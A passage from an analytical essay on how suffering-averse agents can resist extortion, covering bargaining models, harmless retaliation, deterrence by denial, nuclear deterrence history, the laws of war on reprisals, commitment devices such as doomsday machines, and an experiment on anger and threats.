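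Schelling's example of the driver who threatens to smash a new car into an old one is about whether the other driver will give way. It doesn't contradict the rule that a counter-threat must hurt the original threatener more than the side making it, because that rule is about how two parties who are sure to agree divide a gain. Since agreement is certain in Nash's model, the ruthless side never suffers the retaliation. If talks sometimes fail, it has to consider what would happen to it then.

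Suppose talks are equally likely to fail whether or not anyone makes threats, and the averse side retaliates only if the ruthless side carries out its threat. The ruthless side then weighs what it gains from a threat if talks succeed against what it loses if they fail.

| Averse side's counter-threat | Ruthless side's gain if talks succeed | Its loss if talks fail | Threatening stops paying if talks fail more than |
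|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 5 | 71% of the time |
| Harmless destruction | 5 | 25 | 17% of the time |
| Causing suffering | 25 | 25 | 50% of the time |

A counter-threat of harmless destruction now deters the ruthless side even when talks usually succeed. A counter-threat to cause suffering can also deter it, as Schelling's argument suggests, but only if talks fail at least half the time. If they fail less than about 38% of the time, this second counter-threat makes threatening the averse side more attractive than if there were no counter-threat.

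The parties in Nash's model also never refuse to discuss terms under threat. If the averse side did refuse, it would get 10 instead of 37.5 and the ruthless side would get 35 instead of 62.5, so each would lose 27.5. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) argues that protection against extortion depends on being unwilling, unavailable or unable to negotiate. In his example, two countries are negotiating tariffs on cheese and cars. One could get better terms by threatening a punitive tariff on something else, but not if the other country's negotiators have no authority to discuss other goods.

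### Ignoring harm done only for leverage

Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on bargaining theory, objects in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that the coco value rewards people for inventing worse ways to hurt one another. If you could do something that makes no difference to you but that your opponent would pay $1,000 to prevent, you would receive $500 under the coco value for not doing it. Diffractor proposes using a disagreement point that is an equilibrium, so that if talks failed, each side would be doing what is best for itself given what the other does.

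In the bargain over 100, the ruthless side would not give up 5 to cause suffering once it had nothing to gain. The disagreement point is then 40 each, and both sides get 50. The averse side loses nothing by being unable to retaliate, because the only threat against it is gone. This can matter a lot. In Kohlberg and Neyman's example, the player who can leave both sides with nothing gets 1 instead of 3 when she has to act in her own interest, and the other player gets 5.

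An equilibrium can include harm that the ruthless side would do anyway. If causing the suffering earned it 5, perhaps because cruelty was the cheapest way to produce something, it would have 45 without an agreement and the averse side would have 10. The averse side's share under an agreement would be only 32.5. The ruthless side would then be offering to give up a profitable practice in return for compensation, as in a trade, although the averse side would still be worse off than if the ruthless side did not exist.

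One commenter on Diffractor's post points out that this gives agents a reason to change their preferences before they bargain. If the ruthless side came to enjoy causing the suffering enough to gain 5 from it, it would get 67.5 under the rule instead of 50. MacAskill worried about groups that modify themselves in this way. The commenter doesn't think this incentive is a very strong objection, because other bargaining rules may also reward people for changing or misreporting what they want.

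The commenter also questions whether a harmful threat is irrelevant if the agent can choose its policy in advance. A ruthless side expecting 50 would want to commit to causing the suffering if this could raise its share to 62.5. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) likewise suggests that an equilibrium may be the wrong disagreement point. It studies agents in distant parts of the universe who might cooperate without communicating. In one of its examples, Nash's threats would leave one player with −3 and the other with 2, but neither could improve its bargaining outcome by choosing a different threat.

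Diffractor mentions two other difficulties. A game may have many equilibria, so the parties would still have to agree on one, and it is unclear how to extend the rule to more than two players. I think the proposal makes most sense where parties can choose the rule before they know who will have the nastier weapons, or where an arbitrator can impose it. A ruthless side that can already bind itself has no reason to accept a rule that lowers its payoff by 12.5.

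### Making threats count for less

A community could also give threats less weight in the calculation. If a party's share depended on a quarter of the difference between the disagreement payoffs instead of half, an averse side with no counter-threat would get 43.75. The ruthless side would also have less reason to develop worse threats. Under Nash's rule, it would pay up to 5 beforehand for a way to increase the threatened harm by 10, but only up to 2.5 under the weaker rule.

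Similar reasoning applies to weapons. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, study parties that can spend resources on "guns" before they bargain. Guns may improve a party's disagreement point (what it would get without an agreement), but buying them leaves less to share. When the parties are alike, both do best under the equal sacrifice solution, which gives the disagreement point the least influence of the rules compared. The researchers conclude that norms against threats can reduce the costs of conflict, even when those norms look like mere rhetoric.

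*Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* adds the possibility of trade. If the gains from trade are large, the parties can remain at peace without arming under at least one of the rules that give threats less influence, whereas under Nash bargaining they always arm to some extent. If the gains are small enough, they arm under every rule studied. A suffering-averse agent thus has some hope of persuading others to discount threats when everyone would gain a lot from trade. But these results mostly concern waste that both sides would like to avoid. They give less reason to expect restraint from a ruthless side that can make a terrible threat at little loss to itself and has little to fear in return.

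### When fewer options help

Diffractor rejects the axiom that extra options can't hurt a player, using the game of Chicken as a counterexample. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver whose car has no steering wheel can't swerve, so a sensible opponent will. If that driver gained the ability to swerve, the opponent could demand that they use it.

Schelling had made the same point about bargaining, where he writes that "weakness is often strength" and freedom may only be freedom to give in. He imagines a buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house but bets a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000. If the bet is enforceable and the seller knows about it, the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

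This is compatible with the result that removing threats can't help in Nash's model. Nash's parties commit themselves to what they will do if talks fail but remain free to accept any division of the total. Schelling's buyer gives up some of that freedom. Suppose the averse side has a charter that forbids it to accept less than 50, and nobody can change the charter before the talks end. A ruthless side that has already committed itself to its threat would get only 35 if the talks failed, so it should accept 50. The charter would then get the averse side 50, compared with 45 from the harmless counter-threat. But if the ruthless side had already bound itself to accept no less than 62.5, the talks would fail and it would carry out its threat.

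An objection to causing suffering doesn't by itself provide this advantage. It rules out one way to retaliate but leaves the agent free to meet the threatener's demand, and the agent's concern for the potential victims gives it a strong reason to comply. Schelling suggests that a law could require the immediate confinement of a kidnapped person's friends and relatives so that the kidnapper couldn't collect a ransom from them, though he admits this may be impractical.

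## Retaliation that causes no suffering

In the bargain over 100, the averse side got better terms by threatening destruction that causes no suffering than by threatening to cause suffering. An agent that refuses to cause suffering at all could also retaliate in this way. A company that loses an empty warehouse is worse off without anyone suffering, and so is a dictator who loses office and retires comfortably abroad. The case against such an agent's counter-threats wrongly assumes that retaliation must cause suffering to hurt the threatener.

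*Deterrence theory* (Quackenbush, 2010) says that a state that wants to deter an attack must persuade potential attackers that it has an effective military capability, could impose unacceptable costs on them and would carry out its threat. *Deterrence Theory, Then and Now* (Zagare, 2013) calls a threat capable if carrying it out would hurt the other side. When both sides know each other's preferences, a threat fails unless it is both capable and credible. If someone averse to causing suffering has a destructive weapon, their threat to use it can be capable without being credible. A more destructive weapon may not help much, since Quackenbush cites evidence that countries without nuclear weapons do not seem especially cautious towards countries that have them. Harmless retaliation is usually credible because the agent would be willing to carry it out, but the threatener may not lose enough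 to care.

Whether he does depends on what he values and what the agent can get at.

| Means | What the threatener must value | What the agent must be able to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying resources | Property, projects or power, apart from any suffering they spare him | The resources, without harming anyone who depends on them |
| Seizing resources | The same | The resources, and a safe way to hold them |
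| Ending trade | Future dealings with the agent | Nothing of his, but it must supply something he can't easily get elsewhere |
| Punishment by third parties | Money, liberty, office or standing | People able and willing to punish, and evidence that convinces them |
| Deterrence by denial | What he hopes to gain from the threat | The intended victims, the weapon or the resources he demands |

### Destroying and seizing

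Harmless retaliation avoids the objection to causing suffering, but the agent still needs a reason to retaliate once the damage is done. Suppose that to retaliate, a suffering minimizer must use resources that could otherwise prevent 5 units of suffering. After the threatener carries out his threat, the minimizer has a reason to keep those resources. That reason is a tenth as strong as its reason not to cause 50 units of suffering, so a modest chance of discouraging further threats could outweigh it. An agent bound by a constraint against causing suffering is like anyone else who must give up resources to retaliate, and it may do so out of anger or to protect its reputation.

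Seizing resources can give the minimizer a reason to retaliate. If it spends 5 to take 15 from the threatener, it has 10 more to spend on reducing suffering, so he should expect it to follow through. But he should also expect it to take the 15 if he leaves it alone, and a loss he will incur either way doesn't deter him. The minimizer therefore has to make its restraint as believable as its retaliation. Trading partners might help. If they would stop dealing with a thief but would accept the seizure as compensation for a real injury, and their trade is worth more than 10 to the minimizer, it will take the resources only when someone has wronged it.

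### Things that only other people prize

An agent that cares only about suffering has an unusual advantage here, because it does not itself value most of what other people treasure. Suppose a ruler has covered a lifeless island with monuments to himself. He values them at 100, and an opponent could blow them up using resources worth 1. An opponent that admired the monuments and valued them at 30 would lose 31 by destroying them, while a suffering minimizer would lose only the 1.

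The minimizer can threaten the ruler's monuments at little sacrifice because it doesn't mind losing them, which is the same advantage the ruler has when he threatens suffering. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* suggests that extortion becomes less attractive when people share more values, because a threat is then more likely to hurt the person who makes it. Shared values would also make this kind of retaliation more harmful to the minimizer.

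The ruler may grieve for his monuments, which a minimizer has to count, though his grief may be slight compared with the suffering he threatened to cause. A company or a machine may feel nothing when it loses property, but its employees or customers might suffer. Neighbours who love monuments may also come to fear an agent that destroys them so easily and join forces against it. The agent must also be willing to leave the target alone if the threatener refrains from threats. If the ruler's most prized possession were a factory farm, a minimizer would want to close it whether or not he made threats, so he would gain little by refraining.

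### How large the loss must be

Suppose a threatener gains 20 if the target yields and pays 5 to carry out the threat if it refuses. He is certain to carry it out, and the target is certain to retaliate when he does. Let *y* be the chance that the target yields and *L* the loss that its retaliation would impose on him. On average, making the threat brings him

20*y* − (1 − *y*)(5 + *L*).

This is negative, so that he does better to make no threat, if

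*L* > 20*y*/(1 − *y*) − 5.

| How often the target yields | Loss needed if retaliation is certain | Loss needed if retaliation has an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | More than 0 | More than 0 |
| 50% | More than 15 | More than 30 |
| 75% | More than 55 | More than 110 |
| 90% | More than 175 | More than 350 |
| 99% | More than 1,975 | More than 3,950 |

The required loss rises so steeply because the threatener faces retaliation only when the target refuses. If the target yields nine times in ten, he gains 20 nine times for each time he faces retaliation. To deter him, a target that almost always yields would have to destroy many times what he hoped to gain, which may be more than it can reach. If the target can destroy at most 100 of his resources, it can deter him only if it yields less than 84% of the time. A target that refuses half the time needs to be able to destroy much less, and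 one that refuses more than four times in five doesn't need to retaliate at all.

The formula doesn't include the amount of suffering the threatener threatens to cause. A loss of slightly more than 15 can deter a threat to cause 1,000 units of suffering, provided the target would refuse half the time. But the more suffering is threatened, the harder a suffering-averse agent will find it to refuse. Harmless retaliation alone is therefore unlikely to protect an agent that can't bring itself to refuse, and it works better alongside a policy of refusing demands.

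A threatener who can still back down after a refusal has less to fear from retaliation, since he can avoid it by not carrying out his threat. But because he can back down, his target has less reason to believe the threat.

### Ending trade and calling on others

The agent can end trade without access to the threatener's territory, by no longer supplying something he wants. This penalty is easy to start but often small. If the trade is worth 3 a year to him, the agent must stop for at least five years to take 15 from him, and for more than 58 years to take 175, even if he doesn't discount future losses. The agent also loses its own gains from the trade, and the threatener loses less if he can find another supplier. The penalty causes no suffering only if his population can manage without the goods.

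Third parties can punish a threatener even when his target has paid. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* proposes a coalition that punishes every illegitimate threat, and points out that modern societies already do something similar by making extortion a crime. This changes the calculation a great deal. If the penalty *P* follows the threat itself, whether or not the target yields, it deters when

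*P* > 20*y* − 5(1 − *y*).

At *y* = 50%, *P* must exceed 7.5, and at 90% it must exceed 17.5. Even if the target always pays, a penalty of just over 20 is enough if it is certain to be imposed. If the authorities catch only one extortionist in four, the penalty must be four times as large, which is still at most 80. So laws against extortion are most useful to people who could never bring themselves to refuse, and a fine can be enough to deter a threatener who has money to lose.

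It can be hard to find someone to enforce them. A citizen can go to the police, but states and other powerful parties may have no higher authority to turn to. A coalition may demand payment for its help, as in the bargaining example where a third party with a threat of its own kept the whole benefit. The coalition also needs to know that a threat was made, and a frightened target may prefer to pay quietly.

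### Making the threat fail

Deterrence by denial means discouraging an attack by making it fail instead of by punishing it. In *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), Sagan recommends it against biological weapons and cyberattacks, saying the United States should protect its people and infrastructure so well that no enemy could use such weapons effectively. Denial doesn't depend on a willingness to retaliate. A vaccine, for example, works whether or not the government that distributed it would retaliate.

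Denial also makes retaliation more effective. If better protection makes the threatened harm small enough that the target yields 50% of the time instead of 90%, the loss that retaliation must impose falls from 175 to 15. Denial can also reduce what the threatener stands to gain. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* suggests holding resources that an extortionist can't use, such as knowledge or a degree, but acknowledges that this may not be very practical. If a threatener could get only 5 from the target's resources instead of 20, the required loss at *y* = 90% would fall from 175 to 40.

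However, defences can provoke opponents. Quackenbush thinks national missile defence can make deterrence more stable. Zagare disagrees somewhat, and expects an American system to undermine stability in the long run if it antagonizes Russia or China.

An agent that cares about everyone also has the hardest time protecting those it cares about. Someone who fears only for himself can build a wall, but if Alice threatens animals on her own land, Bob can't protect them. A threatener who knows that his target cares about all suffering can choose victims he already controls or create new beings to threaten. Unless the target can reach the victims or disable whatever would be used to hurt them, it can only deny the threatener the resources he demands.

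### A threatener who minds only suffering

If a threatener cares only about suffering, and minds everybody's, then carrying out a threat to cause it would hurt him too. He would lose closer to 100 than to 5, so he would be bad at extortion. The hard case is a threatener who minds only his own suffering, or only that of his family and followers. Money matters to him as a way of avoiding that suffering, so taking it leaves him worse off by his own standards only if it causes some, and then the retaliation isn't harmless.

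Effective retaliation against this threatener must cause suffering or at least let it happen. An agent bound only by a rule against causing suffering might be able to withhold a painkiller it has been supplying, if it thinks this is different from inflicting the pain. A suffering minimizer sees no difference, but it can still deter him by denial, since he gains nothing if he can't get the resources he is demanding.

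Most threateners probably care about other things as well, but perhaps not very much. If such a threatener cares only a tenth as much about losing property as the one in the table, the agent must destroy more than 150 to have the effect of 15. The deterrent may then be possible but require too many resources to be practical.

### What replaced chemical and biological retaliation

Some states have given up retaliation in kind, which means answering a harm with a harm of the same type. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States in November 1969. In May 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the country would give up chemical weapons too, even for retaliation, once a global treaty banning them took effect. The country still had a fearsome deterrent after both decisions. *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats* (Sagan, 2000) examines the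 policy of "calculated ambiguity" that replaced retaliation in kind. Officials promised an overwhelming response to any chemical or biological attack but would not say whether it would be nuclear. Supporters argued that no other threat was strong enough for a country that could no longer retaliate in kind.

They often cited the 1991 Gulf War. At Camp David in December 1990, Bush privately decided not to answer an Iraqi chemical attack with chemical or nuclear weapons, but he left the question open in public. Secretary of State James Baker told Iraq's foreign minister that if Iraq used such weapons, the United States would also aim to remove the Iraqi regime. Baker later wrote that he deliberately gave the impression that nuclear retaliation was possible. Iraq did not use its chemical or biological weapons, and Iraqi officials afterwards said the American warnings were the reason.

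Sagan doubts that this shows nuclear threats worked. Saying they had been threatened with nuclear weapons could win the officials sympathy abroad, and at home it looked better to have saved the Iraqi people from a holocaust than to have feared for themselves. Bush had also warned Saddam Hussein in a letter not to sponsor terrorism or destroy Kuwait's oil fields, and he did both. If the threat to his regime deterred him, that would be encouraging for suffering-averse agents, because it was aimed at his power and not at his people. But nobody can separate its effect from that of the nuclear hints, and carrying it out would have meant a longer war.

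Bush and Baker revealed the bluff in their memoirs, which made it harder to repeat. Sagan expects later presidents to make more explicit threats so that adversaries won't assume they are bluffing, and this could lead presidents into what he calls a commitment trap. He argues that a president's threat does little to change an adversary's view of American interests or military strength. It raises the chance that he will retaliate mainly because backing down would damage his reputation. That makes the threat more credible, but it also makes the president more likely to use nuclear weapons when he would rather not.

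Sagan's main example is the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962, John F. Kennedy warned that the United States would act if Cuba acquired the means to attack the country. When Soviet missiles were discovered in Cuba in October, he told his advisers, "Last month I should have said that we don't care." He felt that his warning obliged him to respond.

Nuclear threats can also make an accidental attack more likely. During the Gulf War, Iraq had 25 biological and 50 chemical warheads for its Scud missiles. Sagan cites evidence that Saddam Hussein had authorized a special unit to fire them if a nuclear weapon destroyed Baghdad. On 28 January 1991, American bombs set off an ammunition store near Basra, and the explosion was so large that the Soviet and Israeli governments asked Washington whether it was nuclear. If the missile unit had mistaken an explosion in Baghdad for a nuclear strike,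 it might have launched a chemical or biological attack that nobody had meant to order.

Sagan recommended in 2000 that the United States promise "certain, swift, and devastating" conventional retaliation instead. He accepts that this would weaken deterrence somewhat, but thinks avoiding a nuclear war justifies the loss. The United States did not take his advice, and in 2023 he was still objecting that official policy allowed a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks. He now proposes directing deterrent threats at an adversary's military power and senior leaders, because dictators may care little about their civilians but do care about their armies, staying in power and their own lives.

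Conventional bombing kills and maims people, so even Sagan's alternative would be unacceptable to a constraint-bound agent. The American experience supports the narrower idea that a state can give up one type of retaliation and find another that its enemies may fear. It also shows how tempting it is to choose a worse one. But the United States has nuclear weapons and the world's most powerful conventional forces, so its experience is weak evidence of how a state would fare if it had renounced every way of causing suffering.

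### The ban on reprisals against civilians

The law of war also forbids some kinds of retaliation. Moir (2024), in *Reserving the objectionable*, explains that a belligerent reprisal is a normally unlawful act that a state commits in wartime to make its enemy stop breaking the law. It differs from revenge because the state must first try other means and give reasonable warning. The reprisal must also be proportionate and end when the enemy's violations do.

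Governments have gradually limited whom they may target in reprisals. A 1929 treaty protected prisoners of war. The 1949 Geneva Conventions added the wounded, the sick, and civilians in occupied territory, but not civilians in the enemy's own country. Additional Protocol I of 1977 banned reprisal attacks on all civilians, but left states free to fight enemy forces as before.

Several legal scholars Moir cites believe that fear of reprisals prevents violations, though this is hard to prove. There is wider agreement that actual reprisals tend to provoke more violence. Britain and Germany both justified their escalating bombing raids in the Second World War as reprisals. The victims are also seldom the people who broke the law. Françoise Hampson has argued that civilians share responsibility for what their state does, so it is too simple to call them innocent. Moir replies that this argument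 amounts to collective punishment and would also excuse a first strike on them. A suffering minimizer would count the victims' pain whether or not they share responsibility.

The United Kingdom accepted the protocol in 1998 with a reservation, which the International Committee of the Red Cross printed in *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom* (1998). If an enemy makes serious and deliberate attacks on civilians, Britain claims the right to take measures that the protocol would otherwise forbid, solely to make the attacks stop. It must first give a formal warning, and only the highest level of government can make the decision. The minister, Tony Lloyd, told Parliament that the reservation kept "our right to threaten reprisals" and that any such measures would be a last resort (Hansard, 1998).

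Because treaties are public, even a government that only wanted to bluff would need this right. But the reservation also covers carrying out the reprisals. Moir considers the reservation incompatible with the protocol's purpose. If Moir is right, the ban may still bind Britain or, on another view, Britain may not be a party to the protocol.

Britain also declared that the protocol's new rules do not apply to nuclear weapons, so its nuclear deterrent would be unaffected even if its reservation on reprisals had no legal force. States that accepted the ban without reservations could still threaten an enemy's army and government.

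### How warring states respond to violations

*The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow, 2009) tests whether states at war respond to violations of the laws of war with violations of their own. The data cover wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Each case records how one side treated one enemy on one of nine issues, such as how France treated German prisoners in the First World War. Morrow and his assistants judged how serious and how frequent the violations were and sorted the cases into four levels of compliance. Of 947 cases with evidence, 41% showed full compliance, 32% high compliance, 21% low compliance and 6% noncompliance.

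Enemies tended to behave alike. Morrow compared the two sides in 1,066 cases, counting each pair twice, once from each side, and leaving out declarations of war. The two sides were at the same level in 580 cases and more than one level apart in only 76. Shared circumstances could explain some of this, but he still found reciprocity after allowing for the issue, the intensity of the war and other factors. Responses to violations were 28% to 162% stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty than when one or neither had. The match was far from exact, and Morrow does not regard it as simple tit for tat.

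States' compliance depended about as much on the issue a rule covered as on the enemy's behaviour. States complied best with the rules on chemical and biological weapons and worst with those on civilians. Fear of retaliation in kind might explain the good record on chemical weapons, but Morrow emphasizes that soldiers can't use them unless their commanders hand them out, whereas any armed soldier can shoot a civilian. His data also end before the United States gave up chemical retaliation, so we can't tell from them whether giving it up made an attack more likely.

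Morrow found little sign that states responded to a violation on one issue with a violation on another. Of the 28 possible links between issues he examined, five were statistically significant by a lenient standard, and two of those ran in the wrong direction. The data cover only breaches of the laws of war, so they would not include a state that responded lawfully by seizing assets or ending trade. The finding therefore may not apply to an agent that hopes to answer cruelty with a different, harmless penalty.

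The results on treaties come closer to the case of a scrupulous party facing an unscrupulous one. The two sides' combined record was worst when only one had ratified the relevant treaty, worse even than when neither had. Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, had already reported that ratification makes democracies more likely to comply but has no effect on other states. A democracy that has ratified alone may therefore hold back while its enemy does not. The combined record was worse when the only state to ratify was a democracy, although there were few such cases. This is some evidence that one-sided restraint leaves a party exposed, but it is weak because states that ratify alone may face unusually lawless enemies.

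Morrow also looked for wars in which one side largely kept the rules while the other broke them badly and often. He found few. In most of them, the better-behaved side had little chance to retaliate, for example because it had hardly any aircraft. It seems to have deliberately chosen not to respond in kind in only seven cases, all concerning the treatment of the wounded. Morrow concludes that unilateral restraint in response to such violations is rare. He can't tell how often a scrupulous state deterred violations, because if its enemy also kept the rules, the case looks the same as one in which neither side wanted to break them. Even the states that spared the enemy's wounded were still fighting a war, and their opponents had good reason to fear their armies.

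## Binding oneself to retaliate

When harmless retaliation would not be enough to deter a threatener, a suffering minimizer may want to threaten something it would have no reason to carry out afterwards. It then needs a commitment device, an arrangement that makes an agent do something later that it would not choose to do at that point. Brams and Kilgour, in *Optimal Deterrence*, think nuclear states need one too. They criticize Gauthier's early defence of retaliation, arguing that empty threats invite attack and that his reasoning makes sense only if precommitments guarantee retaliation.

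### Machines that retaliate

The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn imagined the most extreme device of this kind. *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (Kahn, 2014), an excerpt from his 1960 book, describes a country that spends perhaps $10 billion on a machine that could destroy all human life, buries it deep underground, and connects it to a computer and hundreds of sensors. If five nuclear bombs explode over the country, the machine goes off. Nobody has to be willing to retaliate, so an attacker can't hope that the victims will relent.

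Kahn meant this machine as a caricature and rejected it. According to the Hudson Institute, he wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents and controllable. His machine is frightening and inexorable, but if it failed to deter, it would kill too many people and nobody could intervene. He thought most leaders would rather accommodate an enemy to the point of surrender, or accept a large risk of surprise attack, than buy one. It is hard to make any such machine both inexorable and controllable. A suffering minimizer that can stop its machine will want to do so as soon as deterrence has failed.

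The Soviet Union built a less drastic system, called Perimeter or Dead Hand, which entered service in 1985. By most accounts it normally stays switched off. Once leaders activate it in a crisis, it monitors seismic, radiation and pressure sensors for signs of nuclear explosions and checks whether the line to the General Staff still works. If it detects explosions and the line is dead, authority to launch passes to duty officers in a deep bunker, who can fire command rockets that radio launch orders to the remaining missiles. Accounts differ on how much discretion the officers have.

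Soviet commanders worried that operators would have pangs of conscience and tried to push through a computerized design, according to Kirkus Reviews on a history by the journalist David Hoffman. In ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, Hoffman calls the officers in the bunker a "human firewall". Some people think the officers would have released the rockets without hesitation, and others think they would have deliberated first. Putting people in the system makes accidents less likely, but it also brings back doubt about whether anyone would retaliate.

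Perimeter could not have deterred an enemy who had never heard of it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) quotes the lead Soviet arms negotiator of the time, who said his own military never told him about it. Hoffman told ABC News that Perimeter was meant to relieve the pressure on ageing leaders, who could switch it on and wait instead of launching missiles because of a warning that might be wrong.

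For a suffering minimizer, a secret device is worse than none. In the earlier example, a commitment to answer 100 units of suffering with 50 cut the chance of the harm from 0.4 to 0.1 and expected suffering from 40 units to 15. If the threatener doesn't know about the commitment, the chance stays at 0.4, and the harm and retaliation together cause 150 units, so expected suffering rises to 60. The device is worth having only if the chance that he knows about it and believes it exceeds 4/9, or about 44%.

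A constraint-bound agent would refuse to build a machine that might make people suffer, no matter who or what triggers it, but it could accept one that only takes money. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists escrow payments, assurance contracts and legal contracts among the commitment devices that people could adapt for AI agents. For example, two trading partners could each deposit money with a third party and agree that either one forfeits its deposit if it makes a threat. The other side must consent to this arrangement before any dispute begins.

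### False alarms

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The system had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for launches. Stanislav Petrov, the engineer on duty, suspected an error and waited for corroboration, but none came. A machine that retaliated on such a warning could have started a nuclear war. Kahn's machine and Perimeter look for explosions, which are harder to detect falsely, although when an ammunition store blew up near Basra in 1991, two governments asked whether the blast was nuclear.

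In the example, the commitment prevents 30 expected units of suffering. Let *f* be the chance that the device goes off by mistake during the same period and *R* the suffering that it causes when it goes off. The device is worth having if

30 > (0.1 + *f*) × *R*.

At *R* = 50, this holds until *f* reaches 0.5. With no false alarms, it holds until *R* reaches 300.

| Chance of a false alarm | Retaliation must cause less than |
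|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 0.05 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 150 |
| 0.2 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 50 |

A suffering minimizer could accept a device with nearly even odds of hurting people by mistake, but those odds, *f*, cover the whole time that the device is active. If the chance of a false alarm is 5% a year and the minimizer faces only one threat, the device stops being worth having after about 14 years. A minimizer that can tell when a threat is likely should therefore switch its device on only at those times, as the Soviet Union apparently planned to do with Perimeter.

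A false alarm can also provoke the other side. If the threatener responded to a mistaken attack by inflicting the 100 units of suffering, each false alarm would cause 150 units, and the device would be worth having only if *f* were below one in six. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that in a large network, commitments triggered by a few agents could trigger others and do far more damage. It also warns that using AI agents to make threats removes people from the decision, which could be disastrous if a nuclear submarine's warning system made an error.

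False alarms weaken deterrence as well, because someone who may be punished anyway has less to lose by misbehaving. If Bob's device had a one-in-three chance of destroying Alice's $2,000 even when she left him alone, pressing her button would raise her expected loss from his device by only about $1,333.

### Reputation and forfeits

An agent without a machine can rely on its reputation. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann notes that carrying out a threat makes an agent's later threats more credible, while backing down makes them less credible. A suffering minimizer can include this effect in its calculation. Suppose it expects three more threats like the one above, and that nobody will believe its counter-threats if it backs down now, which would raise the expected suffering from each threat from 15 units to 40. Backing down would then add 75 units in total, more than the 50 that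 retaliating would cause, so it should retaliate.

But if everyone knows there will be exactly three more threats, reputation fails for the same reason that cooperation fails in a game with a known last round. Reputation works better when nobody knows how many threats are still to come.

An agent can also stake something other than its reputation. The minimizer could give a bank resources that would prevent 60 units of suffering and instruct the bank to destroy them if the minimizer fails to retaliate. It would then rather retaliate and cause 50 units of suffering than lose the deposit. This would not work if the bank instead gave the deposit to an effective charity, because the minimizer would be just as happy for the charity to have it.

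The threatener could still pay to avoid retaliation. After carrying out his threat, he could offer the minimizer resources that would prevent slightly more than 10 units of suffering, and it would do better to take them and lose its deposit. If the deposit were 200, he would have to offer more than 150. If retaliation would hurt him more than that payment, a large deposit could turn a threat to cause suffering into a harmless fine. But if he refused to pay, the minimizer would have to cause the suffering or lose the deposit. A constraint-bound agent would always lose the deposit, so it shouldn't make one.

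### Leaving something to chance

Schelling points out that the risk of a threat failing is a reason not to threaten more than necessary. If the only punishment available is too severe, the threatener can commit to a lottery that sometimes imposes it. In his simplest model, some adversaries will not give way to any threat, and the rest give way once the chance of punishment is high enough. The threatener then does best to set the chance only slightly above that level.

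Suppose 0.1 of the minimizer's 0.4 risk comes from people whom nothing would deter, and the other 0.3 from people who would be deterred by at least a one-in-four chance of retaliation. A device that retaliates one time in four would leave expected suffering at 11.25 units, compared with 15 for one that always retaliates. It would probably also cause less accidental damage. Schelling compares such threats to a watchdog, whose readiness to bite intruders also makes it more likely to bite innocent passers-by.

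A lottery is less attractive if threateners respond gradually. If the chance of an attack falls steadily from 0.4 to 0.1 as the chance of retaliation rises from 0 to 1, a device that retaliates half the time leaves expected suffering at about 31 units. In either case the lottery has to be binding, because a minimizer that can ignore the result will do so whenever the result is to retaliate.

Schelling also describes threats in which the danger comes from the situation itself. A driver whose hitchhiker has pulled a gun can press the accelerator to the floor and keep it there until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The driver doesn't have to want a crash or decide to cause one. Similarly, a limited war may deter an aggressor because neither side can be sure of keeping it limited. Getting through one crisis safely doesn't discredit the threat, because a real risk of disaster doesn't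 lead to disaster every time.

Creating a risk of accidental harm helps an agent that would never deliberately retaliate. A constraint-bound agent might even accept this if its constraint covers deliberate harm but allows small risks of accidents, as in Kavka's example of a driver speeding to hospital with a patient. But an agent that cares about everyone's suffering will find the risk harder to bear than its opponent does. Suppose an accident would cause 1,000 units of suffering, the threatener cares about only 200 of them, and his demand is worth 20 units to each side. The minimizer would rather give way once the risk exceeds 2%, while the threatener would hold out until it reached 10%. Schelling recommends creating risks that only the other side can end, by withdrawing. This would stop the minimizer from giving way, but would leave it exposed to the full risk if the threatener were stubborn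 or slow to understand.

### Anger

In the anger model that Dufwenberg and colleagues tested in their February 2025 working paper, making a threat can itself make it credible, because a player who threatens expects the threat to work and is angrier if it fails. The first player can foresee this anger and so shares.

Their experiment also included a version of the game in which the first player had to grab twice before the second could respond. In sessions that allowed messages, the second player could send one after the first grab.

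Across all the games, first players shared 41% of the time without messages and 58% with them. Just over half of the messages were threats. In the two-step version, first players who had already grabbed once backed down 55% of the time after a threat and 34% after another kind of message. When they grabbed again, second players punished 43% of the time after threats, compared with 23% after other messages. Allowing messages raised the pair's combined earnings by $1.05 on average, although first players earned less.

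Second players later rated their anger from 0 to 10. Their anger at a grab averaged 4.6 in the simple game. In the two-step version, it averaged 3.2 after the first grab and 5.4 after the second. Players who reported more anger punished more, and those who had mostly sent threats reported slightly more anger when the other player ignored them. These ratings fit the model, but the researchers collected them after the games, when players who had punished might have wanted to explain why.

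The same survey gives some reason to doubt that anger would help a suffering-averse agent. Second players who described themselves as more willing to give to good causes punished less often. Those who sent more threats also tended to describe themselves as less altruistic, although this difference was weak. The researchers advise caution because most participants gave themselves similar ratings and the compared groups were very unequal in size.

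In the model, an altruistic player needs more anger to punish. In the game where a grab leaves the second player with $3, a second player who is indifferent to the first player's payoff punishes if his anger parameter θ is above about 0.018. If he instead values each dollar the first player gets at 50 cents, θ must be above about 0.068, nearly four times as high.

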